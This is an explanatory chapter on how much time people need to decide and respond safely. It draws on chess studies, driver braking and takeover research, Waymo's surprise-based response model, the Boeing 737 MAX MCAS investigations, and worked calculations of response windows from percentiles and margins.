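Vidulich and Tsang measured the loss from a shorter time limit by comparing games the same chess players played under two limits. In 1998 and 1999, twenty grandmasters played both a standard tournament and a blitz tournament in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee, with an average of three minutes per move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in the blitz games. The researchers used 104 pairs of games, matched so that each player faced the same opponents in both tournaments.

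A chess program compared each move with the best one it could find and expressed the difference in pawns, the least valuable pieces. Vidulich and Tsang called any move worse than the program's choice a blunder, so many of their blunders were small. They divided the total loss by the number of moves to get the expected blunder per move. If a player lost half a pawn on one move, a pawn and a half on another and nothing on eight others, the expected blunder per move would be 0.2 pawns.

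| Measure | About 3 minutes a move | About 7.5 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves that were blunders | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average size of a blunder, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Expected blunder per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Supporters of recognition can cite the first row, which shows that a few seconds were enough for most moves. When the grandmasters had one twenty-fourth of the time, 73% of their moves were still as good as any the program could find, down from 80%.

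The last row matters more for deciding whether a time limit is safe. The expected loss per move almost doubled, and it rose for 18 of the 20 players. If blunders had become more frequent but no larger, the loss would have risen only to about 0.26. Most of the increase therefore came from larger blunders, which a test that only counted errors would have missed. The increase of 0.18 was also large for the game, since losers and winners in the standard tournament differed by 0.24.

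The 7.5 seconds was an average, which probably made the loss smaller. A player could move instantly in an obvious position and save the time for a difficult one, and could also think during the opponent's turn. A reviewer given exactly 7.5 seconds for every case could do neither. If cases vary in difficulty, giving the reviewer a total time for the whole batch is likely to do less harm than dividing the same time equally among the cases.

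Vidulich and Tsang's second study shows how the best players use such a budget. They examined 11 world championship matches between seven players, all of whom were world champions at some point in the period. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and another 60 minutes for the next 16. The players averaged more than six minutes per move between moves 11 and 20, but less than two minutes on each of the last five moves before the deadline at move 40. From move 21, the expected blunder per move rose as the deadline approached. It fell sharply in the five moves after the deadline, when the players had more time and slowed down again.

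The researchers then separated moves that took less than a minute from slower ones. For most of the game, the fast moves were better than the slow ones, but just before the deadline the fast moves became much worse. Fast moves by a player with more than five minutes left were much better than fast moves by a player with five minutes or less. The champions could tell when a position did not need much thought, and they played well when they chose to move quickly, but worse when they had to because they were short of time.

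Most of the records give the time only in whole minutes, so a "fast" move could have taken two seconds or fifty. The champions blundered less often on fast moves than after long thought, but their fast blunders were larger and tended to lose more than a pawn. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the positions were harder when the players thought for longer, and that the extra time prevented worse mistakes. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not measure how hard each position was.

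### Why longer thought can go with worse decisions

In a larger study, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) examined more than 215,000 moves from around 3,600 chess games between professional players. They used a chess program to check whether each move was the best available. When they compared moves by the same player in the same game, the longer the player had thought about a move, the less likely it was to be the best one. This pattern alone does not show that thinking is unhelpful.

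In the slowest games, where each player had at least two hours, every extra minute of thought was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of playing the best move. In blitz, every extra second was associated with a drop of about one percentage point. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the time left on the clock, the amount of computation the program needed, and how far the best move was ahead of the second best. Quality also fell steadily from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so the pattern was not the result of a few obvious moves.

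Sunde and colleagues also found that players chose better moves when they had more time left, even though the moves they spent longer on were worse. In games of medium length, each extra minute on the clock was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of playing the best move, among moves that took equally long.

The explanation is that people think longer about what they find hard. Some invented figures show how this produces both results. Suppose a player faces equal numbers of easy and hard positions, with these chances of finding the best move:

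| Position | After 10 seconds | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% |
| Hard | 40% | 60% |

A sensible player will spend 10 seconds on each easy position and three minutes on each hard one. Because the hard positions take longer, the player's slow moves may be right only 60% of the time and the fast ones 95%, even though the extra time helps. Someone who looks only at these records may conclude that thinking makes people worse. If the organisers then limit every move to 10 seconds, the player will do just as well in the easy positions but will find the best move in only 40% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard positions, overall accuracy will fall from 77.5% to 67.5%.

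The players in Sunde and colleagues' data chose how long to think about each move, so their thinking time partly reflects how difficult they found it. Controlling for the program's measures of difficulty cannot fully remove this effect, because a position that is simple for a computer may confuse a person. In Vidulich and Tsang's first study, the tournament rules set the average time, so the comparison is much better evidence of what happens when someone else shortens thinking time.

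Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* that players also tend to think longer in positions where thinking helps more. A strict time limit therefore cuts short the decisions that would have gained most from further thought. Sunde and colleagues cite related evidence that time pressure does the most damage in these positions.

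However, more time is not always better. Sunde and colleagues also cite evidence that less skilled players are more prone to overthinking, and their study did not randomly assign anyone to think for longer. The chess data support giving people the time they would choose to use, but not making everyone think for longer.

This also makes it difficult to say how long deliberation takes. A recorded thinking time depends on the time people had as well as the time they needed. The world champions thought for six minutes about some moves partly because they had 150 minutes available, and in a blitz game they would have had to decide within seconds. Designers need to find the time a hard question requires by testing how accuracy changes with the time limit. They can't simply calculate it from the drift-diffusion model. *An entropic barriers diffusion theory of decision-making in multiple alternative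 tasks* (Fernandez Slezak, Sigman and Cecchi, 2018) found that the model could match the median thinking time in online blitz games but not the full spread of times.

### What a reviewer's speed reveals

Suppose two people review appeals against decisions to stop a disability payment. One takes an average of 30 seconds per appeal, and the other takes six minutes. These times alone don't justify praising the first for efficiency or the second for care.

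The fast reviewer may have seen hundreds of similar appeals and know at once which document settles the matter, like the fire officers in familiar fires. The reviewer may also have taken only 30 seconds because they accept whatever the system recommends, or because they are rushing to get to the 80 appeals still waiting. The slow reviewer may be checking the evidence thoroughly or may be confused by it.

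Slow reviewers may also be thinking about something else. In an experiment Brysbaert describes, researchers occasionally interrupted readers to ask whether their minds had wandered. The readers said yes for 36% of the sentences in easy texts and 42% in difficult ones. When their minds had wandered, they took about a second longer over the sentence and were less likely to answer a question about it correctly. In another study he describes, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation and 69 minutes at home, but understood it equally well.

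Comparing the two reviewers' error rates is a better test if their cases are similar. If the manager sends the most complicated appeals to the slow reviewer, that person may make more mistakes despite being a much better judge. A fairer comparison would give both reviewers some of the same appeals, including a few where the system's recommendation is known to be wrong.

How the times vary is also more informative than the average. Vidulich and Tsang cite studies in which stronger chess players varied their thinking time more than weaker ones. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on most appeals and ten minutes on a few may be doing the same. One who spends 20 seconds on every appeal, whatever its length, is more likely to be approving them without reading. The manager should check whether answers become faster and less accurate towards the end of a shift or when the queue grows, as the champions'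 moves did before a deadline.

A target for speed would make these signs harder to interpret, because reviewers would hurry through the cases that needed more thought. A minimum time gives reviewers the opportunity to deliberate but does not ensure that they do. If the software disables the approve button for two minutes, a careless reviewer can wait without thinking about the case. The manager still needs an error rate to find out whether reviewers are using the time to deliberate.

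### From chess to medicine, law and war

Chess is an unusually good setting for recognition because players can see the whole position, the rules never change, and a bad move is often punished within minutes. Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people become experts through experience only if it gives them immediate and accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task. A judge who refuses bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released, so twenty years of such decisions can make the judge faster and more confident but no more accurate.

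If grandmasters lose accuracy when they have to hurry, judges and doctors probably do too, though the size of the loss may be quite different. A chess player can use extra time to work out the consequences of what is already on the board. But a doctor who lacks a test result may gain nothing from another ten minutes of thought, and may need an hour to get the result.

Surgeons seem to manage their time much as the champions did. Vidulich and Tsang describe a study by Moulton and colleagues in which surgeons slowed down or stopped when they reached a difficult part of an operation or met something unexpected. Some turned off the music or asked the team to stop talking. A system that set a steady pace for the whole operation would take away this option. The surgeons' behaviour shows when they thought they needed more time, but not how many mistakes they avoided by taking it.

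Four minutes can be enough for an expert to deliberate about an unfamiliar emergency. In January 2009, an airliner lost power in both engines after hitting birds near New York, and the pilots landed it on the Hudson River less than four minutes later. The captain considered several options in that time, although he had never been able to practise a water landing in a simulator. This one success does not show how often four minutes will be enough, and experienced pilots can also fail to notice that something is wrong. The pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 had 26,000 hours of flying experience between them but did not recognise that their approach was outside the safety limits, and the plane crashed.

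Training can also change what people do with the time they have. Vidulich and Tsang describe a programme that taught British fire commanders to consider their goals and the likely consequences before acting. Afterwards, the commanders were more likely to plan first and were no slower to respond to unexpected events.

For military command, the American fire officers are a closer comparison than chess players. They directed teams in danger with incomplete information, and the US Army sponsored the research because it wanted to understand decisions under pressure. The officers' times do not show that a minute is enough for most military decisions, including those about targets, because the research did not report error rates and the officers were fast mainly in situations they had met many times before. To justify a one-minute limit, a planner would need to give experienced commanders the same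 realistic cases with one minute and with longer, include some that look routine but are not, and compare how frequent and how serious their mistakes were.

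## Correcting laboratory times for real conditions

A driver who knows when and where a brake signal will appear needs about 0.7 seconds to see it and move a foot from the accelerator to the brake. In one simulator experiment, drivers had to press the same pedal but did not know the car ahead would brake, and they took 3.2 seconds on average to respond.

Experiments tend to supply several things that make people faster, and a real event may supply none of them.

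| In an experiment | In a real event |
|---|---|
| The signal has a marked onset | The danger may develop gradually, with no clear starting point |
| A warning tells people to get ready | People may be thinking about something else |
| One signal comes at a time | Several alarms may sound together and contradict one another |
| People know the possible answers | People may have to work out what they can do |
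| The signal comes often | The event may happen once in a career |
| A false alarm costs nothing | An unnecessary response may cause an accident |

The factors in the last two rows work together. Someone who expects a signal every second or two, and loses nothing by pressing the button too soon, can respond to very weak evidence. A driver who braked hard at every hint of trouble would risk being hit from behind. Drivers therefore have good reason to wait for stronger evidence, so some of the extra time they take on the road is due to caution rather than slowness.

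### Green's braking times

In traffic-safety research, perception-response time is the time from a hazard's appearance to the driver's first braking or steering. Researchers traditionally divided it into stages, such as detecting the hazard, identifying it, deciding and responding. On this view, the time depends mainly on the driver, so an engineer can look up a value and apply it to any road.

In 2000, Marc Green compared many braking studies, whose results varied widely, and concluded that the driver's expectations had the most influence. He proposed three typical times.

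| What the driver expects | Example | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| The signal, including when and where it will come | A brake signal in a test | 0.70–0.75 s |
| Nothing in particular, but the signal is common | The brake lights of the car ahead | 1.25 s |
| Nothing of the kind | An object suddenly moves into the car's path | 1.5 s |

Surprise therefore roughly doubles the time. At 50 km/h, the extra 0.75 seconds adds about 10 metres to the distance the car travels before the driver brakes. Even the shortest time in the table is more than three times as long as the average reaction time for pressing a button, partly because the driver has to move a foot between pedals.

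Heikki Summala agreed with Green that no single braking time is correct, but objected that Green had paid too little attention to urgency in setting the three figures. When a traffic light turned yellow and the driver was already close to the stop line, the median response time was below 1.0 second, rather than Green's 1.25. When an obstacle appeared about four seconds before a collision, unwarned drivers braked after an average of 1.0 to 1.3 seconds, depending on the site, rather than Green's 1.5.

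A later meta-analysis of experiments in which the car ahead braked supports Summala. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Drivers who were closer to the car ahead responded sooner, and the gap in seconds when it started braking accounted for 88% of the variance.

The 88% refers to differences between the averages of whole experiments. Individual drivers can still differ substantially, so anyone setting a minimum time has to allow for the slow ones. But the figure does mean that a braking time from one experiment reflects the scenario as much as the drivers. Green has since acknowledged this limitation.

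### Where to start the clock

Measuring a response time requires a starting point, which an experimenter can create by switching on a light. Real traffic conflicts often have no clear starting point, according to *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023). For example, a driver approaching a tollbooth may see it from far away and brake much later. The time in between is not a response time, because the driver had no reason to brake on first seeing the booth.

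The choice of starting point can greatly change the measured reaction time. Suppose a driver has the right of way, and another car approaches from a side road at a steady 50 km/h. It comes into view 100 metres before the junction, 7.2 seconds before it will cross into the driver's lane. At first this seems normal, because the other car could still slow down and give way. About 32 metres from the junction, it can no longer stop without braking harder than 3 m/s², which is unusually hard for normal driving. The first driver realises something is wrong and brakes one second later.

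| The clock starts when the other car | Measured response time |
|---|---|
| Comes into view | 5.9 s |
| Can no longer stop with normal braking | 1.0 s |
| Crosses into the driver's lane | −1.3 s |

The driver did the same thing in all three rows. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers defined the onset before they use published times to judge whether one group of people was faster than another.

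### A model based on surprise

Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the clock should start at the first surprising observation. They developed the idea at Waymo, a company that makes self-driving cars. Their model has four steps:

1. The driver has a prior belief about what will happen, such as that the car ahead will keep going.
2. The driver sees evidence that conflicts with this belief. The brake lights come on, and the car ahead starts to look bigger.
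3. As more evidence arrives, the driver's belief shifts towards the alternative, that the car ahead is braking and a collision is likely.
4. When the new belief is strong enough to reach a threshold, the driver brakes or steers.

"Belief" here means a set of probabilities, and the driver need not be conscious of it. The threshold involves the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as the bound in the drift-diffusion model.

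An invented example shows how the steps produce different response times. Suppose the driver takes in new evidence every tenth of a second and brakes once the odds that the other car is braking hard reach 10 to 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 10 if the other car brakes hard, but only doubles them if it brakes gently.

| Driver's belief beforehand | Sharp braking | Gentle braking |
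|---|---|---|
| Odds of 1 to 1,000 that the car will brake hard | 0.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Even odds, for example near a traffic queue | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |

In the top left cell, the odds take four steps to rise from 1:1,000 to 10:1, passing through 1:100, 1:10 and 1:1. The times in the table leave out seeing and moving the foot. The rows reproduce Green's finding that expectation affects response time, and the columns reflect Summala's objection that the situation does too. The model also allows for experience. Drivers from San Francisco and Paris may respond at different times to the same manoeuvre because they are used to different traffic.

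### Fitting and testing the model

To apply the model to real driving, the researchers needed a measure of how quickly the evidence builds up. For a car braking ahead, they used the time from the first surprising brake light or slowing to the point where it should be obvious that the gap is closing. They called this the ramp-up time.

They judged that the ramp-up had ended when looming, the rate at which the image of the car ahead grows in the driver's eye, reached 0.05 radians per second. A car 1.8 metres wide reaches this threshold at a distance of 20 metres if the gap is closing at about 40 km/h. At 40 metres, the gap would have to close four times as fast. Drivers who are further behind a car see its image grow more slowly at the same closing speed, which helps to explain why they take longer to respond.

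The data came from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 people in their own daily driving for up to a year. The researchers examined 60 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from it and kept 36. Two people watched each video and marked when the surprise began and when the ramp-up ended, and they discussed any disagreement of 0.3 seconds or more. A straight line fitted to the results gave this formula, with all times in seconds:

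Response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The formula gives 0.63 seconds if the evidence is clear at once and 1.57 seconds if it takes two seconds to become clear. Green's figure of 1.25 seconds for brake lights is right when the evidence takes about 1.3 seconds to become clear, but it is too long for faster events and too short for slower ones.

The researchers then used the formula to predict the averages from four simulator experiments that they had not used to fit it. In each, the car ahead braked unexpectedly.

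| Driver's distance behind | Ramp-up time | Measured average | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s (cars) | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 1.5 s (lorries) | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 2.5 s | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The model explained 62% of the variance between the four averages, and a single time of 1.25 seconds would have been much too short for three of them. These results support the general idea reasonably well, but the test was small. One of the experiments had only eight drivers, and three had longer ramp-ups than any in the data used for the fit. The formula also predicted a time 0.8 seconds too short for the slowest experiment, which would be a dangerous error if someone used it to set a minimum time.

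Predictions for individual drivers are less reliable. Among the 36 real events, the correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounted for only about 30% of the variance. The researchers also chose the looming threshold partly for convenience, to get a good fit without losing too many events.

Waymo has a commercial interest in the model. The company compares its own cars with it, so a model that made people too slow would make the cars look better. But the model driver in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* is always attentive and unimpaired, and leaving out inattentive drivers makes the benchmark harder to beat. In simulations of fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%.

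The same choice makes the unmodified formula unsuitable for setting a minimum time. The researchers removed 20 of the 60 events: 14 because the driver had looked away, one because the driver was drowsy and five because the driver did not respond at all. This proportion would be lower in ordinary driving, because inattentive drivers are more likely to have near-crashes, but a minimum time has to protect these drivers.

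### Drivers who wait on purpose

The model describes a driver who changes their belief once and then makes one emergency manoeuvre. This fits well when the car ahead brakes, because braking early is nearly always right. It fits less well in a head-on conflict, because a driver who sees an oncoming car drift across the centre line has to consider that it may drift back.

*Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues, 2026) combined simulator experiments with recordings of real driving. When the oncoming car crossed the line 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers started braking about 1.0 second before impact on average. When it crossed, or first came into view, about 3.5 seconds before impact, they started braking about 1.3 seconds before impact.

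Response times, measured from the start of the conflict, were 1.5 seconds for the first group and 2.2 seconds for the second, so drivers who had an extra second braked 0.7 seconds later. Muttart and colleagues call this a stimulus–wait–response pattern and interpret the delay as deliberate waiting. Response times also varied more when drivers had more time, with a standard deviation of about half the mean.

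A driver who waits to see whether an oncoming car will return to its own lane loses braking time, but one second of hard braking takes only about 30 km/h off a car's speed, which will not prevent most head-on crashes. If the driver instead swerves left just as the other car returns to its lane, the swerve may cause the crash. In the events where the other driver did correct, the drivers who responded late were the ones who tended to avoid a collision. A late response may therefore be sensible, but this does not prove that waiting is the best policy, because nobody knows in advance which drivers will correct.

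Drivers steered right when the roadside was clear, but when there was an obstacle they rarely did so and were likely to steer left instead. Drivers in a head-on conflict must therefore decide which action to take as well as when to act.

The time drivers take to respond depends partly on the time they have, as thinking time does in chess. In these data, drivers braked 1.5 seconds into a 2.5-second conflict, which left them 1 second to spare. In a 3.5-second conflict, they braked after 2.2 seconds, which left them 1.3. Designers therefore have to measure response times when people have about as much time as the system will allow.

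### Three seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on an assumed response time when it designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function on the 737 MAX airliner. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A false sensor reading could make MCAS do this unnecessarily.

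Pilots could pull back on the control column, which raised the nose but required continuous force. They could trim the aircraft by pressing switches on the control wheel, which moved the stabiliser back and relieved the force. Or they could use two cutout switches to stop all electric movement of the stabiliser. If they trimmed while the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds later.

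**What Boeing assumed.** Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the first crash. According to its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Boeing assumed, following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that a crew would respond to any change in flight condition within three seconds. It also assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement and promptly trim away the force on the column.

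The FAA guidance that the KNKT describes was for testing how an aircraft behaves after a failure. It called for normally allowing at least one second for the pilot to recognize the failure and, for most of a flight, at least three more before the pilot starts to recover. The aircraft passes if it is still controllable after this delay. The test is reassuring only if real pilots seldom take longer, so the minimum delay in the test became, in effect, the longest that pilots were assumed to take. Some accounts give this assumption as four seconds, probably because they include the second for recognition.

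The evidence for the figure was poor. At the FAA's request, JATR, a team from NASA and several countries' aviation authorities, examined the aircraft's certification and published its conclusions in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes JATR as finding no studies to support the guidance on recognition and reaction times. BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet* reports that JATR cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the emergency.

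Boeing also had contrary evidence from its own 2012 simulator test, in which two test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser. One, helped by teamwork, recognised the failure and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognise the failure quickly enough. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated that about four seconds was typical and more than ten was catastrophic, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

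One of the two pilots did not respond in time, which refuted the assumption that every qualified pilot would. Two pilots are too few to estimate a distribution of response times, however. Boeing designed for the typical response although it knew that a slow one could destroy the aircraft.

Because Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, it also rated an unwanted MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The KNKT explains that this rating meant Boeing did not have to do two more rigorous analyses, one of which could have revealed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

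*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes how Boeing tested the pilots' response. Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. It did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement, or the other warnings the fault would set off.

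On both flights that crashed, the captain's control column began to shake around take-off to warn of a stall. Other alerts indicated that the captain's and first officer's instruments were showing different speeds and altitudes. MCAS started only after the crew had retracted the wing flaps. By then the pilots had several problems to explain, and nothing in the cockpit showed that one sensor had caused them all.

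On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the shaking column indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, while the other instruments showed that it was fairly level and flying fairly fast. A message that would have pointed to the faulty sensor was not working on that aircraft. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. The crew reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency, so an air traffic controller then gave them eight heading changes.

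The investigations describe what the pilots did on three flights. On one of these, the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew landed the same aircraft safely.

| Flight | First pull on the column | First use of trim | Recognition of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before | 2–3 s | Time not given | 3 min 40 s |
| Lion Air 610 | Under 2 s | After 10 s | Never |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Time not given | About 12 s | Used the cutout switches after the second MCAS movement |

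Both Lion Air captains pulled on the column within three seconds, so Boeing's assumption was correct for that action. The KNKT notes that they were responding to the growing force on the column rather than to MCAS. Pulling back when the nose drops is a basic skill, and the pilots felt the signal through their hands.

The assumption failed for the next action, trimming. On flight 610, the captain first trimmed after ten seconds, and the next time after eight. At the normal rate, MCAS would move the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, but it could reach its limit of 2.5 degrees in about nine, so a pilot who waited for the movement to end had about three times as much to undo.

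Recognising the problem took far longer. The crew of the earlier flight needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it, more than 70 times Boeing's three seconds, even though they had discussed the aircraft's recent faults with an engineer before take-off. They had that long only because the captain kept making a simple correction, trimming the nose back up.

The captain of flight 610 did the same for several minutes, while the first officer looked for the right checklist. The first officer began reading it about four minutes after the captain first told him to carry out its opening steps from memory. The captain then handed over control without explaining that the aircraft needed constant trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force on the column rose to 103 pounds, well above the 75 pounds that the rules allow even briefly.

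Slow recognition was only one cause of the crash. The KNKT also criticises the crew's coordination and notes that, according to training records, the first officer had difficulty with aircraft handling and checklists. A better-trained crew might have coped, but Boeing's assumption was supposed to hold for the pilots who would fly the aircraft, and the earlier crew also needed minutes.

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, the correct step for a runaway stabiliser, but the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before the crash. MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived. The crew had chosen the right action early, but they also needed to get the aircraft back into balance.

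### When a laboratory time applies elsewhere

A laboratory time is a fair estimate for a real event when a trained person makes the same response to the same clear signal. The captains' first pull on the column is close to this case, because the column becoming heavy was a clear signal and they had practised the response for years. Another example is a driver watching for a particular light with a foot ready to move. The designer still has to add any equipment delay and allow for slower people, but does not need to replace the laboratory figure.

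The laboratory time is only a lower bound when the response is the same but the person does not expect the signal or has to judge whether it is real. Expected braking takes 0.7 seconds, while unexpected braking in the four simulator experiments took between 1.0 and 3.2 seconds on average. Half a second is therefore too little time to give drivers, but the laboratory figure does not establish that one second is enough.

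A response time measured on the road is not necessarily a lower bound for other road situations. Green's 1.25 seconds includes the effect of a typical surprise, so drivers may respond faster when the danger is sudden and obvious. Showing that no driver could have braked in time therefore requires evidence from an equally urgent conflict. Anyone setting a minimum time for a slowly developing hazard needs evidence from similar hazards, and should not assume that attentive drivers will begin responding when the machine starts timing.

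A laboratory time does not apply when the person has to do a different task from the one measured. Pulling on a heavy column and working out why it is heavy are different tasks, even if the same failure requires both. Doubling or tripling the time for the first does not give an estimate for the second. On the earlier Lion Air flight, a safety factor of ten would have raised the allowance from three seconds to thirty, still more than three minutes less than the crew needed.

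The same event can require tasks from more than one of these groups, as a handover from a self-driving car does, so a designer has to check each task separately.

For an unfamiliar fault, the designer has to time people on the whole task, with every alarm the fault would set off and without telling them which fault is coming. After the crashes, the NTSB made a similar recommendation, asking the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts a pilot might face when assuming that the pilot will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking such assumptions.

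## Calculating the window a person needs

Once designers have timed people on the whole task under realistic conditions, they can calculate how long a window has to be. The calculation compares two quantities:

Time available = time until the last useful moment − delays in sensing and display

Time needed = a high percentile of the time required + a margin

The window is long enough if the time available is at least equal to the time needed. Working this out takes six steps:

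1. Fix the start and the end of the window for a stated outcome.
2. Subtract the time that the sensors and software take to detect the problem, and the time that the display or alarm takes to present it.
3. Choose the share of responses that must come in time.
4. Find that percentile of the time required. The 95th percentile, for example, is the time by which 95 out of 100 responses have come.
5. Add a margin for anything the measurements left out.
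6. Compare the total with the time available.

People can agree on a number of minutes but mean different windows if they start counting from different events. In January 2008, someone reviewing draft guidance on manual actions for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" The clock could start when a fault occurs or when the operators' instruments first show it. If a leak takes 10 minutes to trigger an alarm, a window of 30 minutes from the start of the leak leaves the operators only 20 minutes after the alarm.

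### How long drivers take to take over

Handovers from automated cars provide the most useful data for this calculation. Under the international standard ISO 21959, the measurement ends when manual driving starts, which some researchers define as when the driver grips the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues instead end it at the driver's first conscious input. In experiments, this usually means turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal more than 10%.

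Their review cites two large collections of cases.

| Cases | Number | Range of means | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From four vehicle manufacturers | 1,143 | 0.83–3.10 s | 1.14 s |
| From published studies | 520 | 0.69–19.79 s | 2.72 s |

The manufacturers' average of 1.14 seconds must come mostly from the companies with the fastest drivers, because counting all four equally would have given at least about 1.4 seconds. A designer who treated 1.14 seconds as typical would greatly underestimate how long drivers took at the manufacturer that averaged 3.10 seconds.

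The longest mean in the published studies, 19.79 seconds, is misleading for a different reason. Drivers can average that long only if nothing forces them to act sooner, so the figure reflects the time they had more than the time they needed.

Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in driving simulators. The manufacturers' cases averaged less than half as long as the published ones, but being in a real car may not explain the whole difference, because the drivers, their tasks and the urgency of the situations probably differed too. An employee paid to watch the road should respond sooner than a customer watching a film, and people in a simulator know that a late response will not hurt anyone. A simulator is useful for comparing two alerts, but designers should check the final times in a real car, with drivers like the ones who will use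 it.

Drivers tend to take over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when doing mentally demanding tasks. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one study but not in another. Liang and colleagues count 23 influences on takeover time, many of them connected, so it is hard to adjust a published figure for a new situation.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve and the times themselves are right-skewed. The median, *m*, is 2.3 seconds, and σ, which sets the spread, is 0.6. The time by which a given share of drivers have responded is:

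t = m × exp(zσ)

The value of *z* comes from the bell curve and is 0 for 50% of drivers, 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. The 95th percentile is therefore 2.3 × exp(0.987), or 6.2 seconds. The mean is m × exp(σ²/2), or 2.75 seconds, which is close to the average in the published studies.

| Window | Drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|
| 2.75 s (the mean) | 38% |
| 3 s | 33% |
| 5 s | 10% |
| 6.2 s (95th percentile) | 5% |
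| 7 s | 3% |
| 9.3 s (99th percentile) | 1% |

A three-second window is longer than the mean takeover time, but it is too short for a third of drivers. Raising the share of drivers who have enough time from 95% to 99% requires another 3.1 seconds, which is more than the average driver needs for the whole takeover.

Now suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h approaches a closed lane. Unlike a car that meets the United Nations regulation, it cannot stop by itself. Its sensors can make out the cones from 400 metres away. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s², the car needs 163 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within the first 237 metres, which the car covers in 6.6 seconds. The software takes 0.5 seconds to confirm what the sensors have found and another 0.3 seconds to sound the alert, which leaves 5.8 seconds. The designer wants a margin of 2 seconds.

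| Figure used for the time required | Time needed, with margin | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.75 s | 5.8 s | Seems long enough |
| 95th percentile | 8.2 s | 5.8 s | 2.4 s too short |
| 99th percentile | 11.3 s | 5.8 s | 5.5 s too short |

A designer who used the mean would approve this car, although about 6% of drivers would start braking too late even after using up the whole margin. To meet the 95% target, the sensors would have to detect the cones from about 490 metres away, or from 600 metres for 99%. If their range is shorter than that, the designer has to change the arrangement.

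Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a similar calculation for nuclear plants. Engineers start with the time between the reactor's shutdown and the outcome they want to avoid, then allow for the delay before the crew gets a cue and the time the physical work takes. They use the crew's median response time to estimate the probability that the crew will not respond within the window.

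### Choosing the percentile and the margin

The share of drivers who must respond in time depends on what happens when they don't. If drivers receive a million alerts a year and respond late to 1% of them, there will be 10,000 late responses a year. That may be acceptable if the cars slow down and stop safely each time, but not if they hit the cones.

It also matters whether the same people are late each time. A failure rate of 5% could mean that every driver is late for one alert in 20, or that one driver in 20 is always late. In the second case, the system is unsuitable for those drivers, even if its overall failure rate is acceptable.

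A set of response times leaves out people who never respond. If 3% of drivers sleep through the alert, a window that works for 95% of all drivers has to work for 98% of those who respond. In this example, that takes 7.8 seconds instead of 6.2, and no window could work for 99% of all drivers.

Estimating a high percentile requires a large experiment. With 40 drivers, there is a 67% chance (0.99 to the power of 40) that none will be as slow as the true 99th percentile. Researchers need about 300 drivers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that slow. With a smaller group, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. If σ were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the mean would rise by only 0.2 seconds, but the 99th percentile would rise from 9.3 to 11.7 seconds.

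The margin allows for things like bad weather and drivers who differ from those in the experiment. It is smaller than the takeover buffer because researchers usually measure the buffer to the point where the system can no longer drive, not to the last useful moment for braking. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that various studies recommended with the takeover times in those studies. The takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffers averaged 6.0 seconds.

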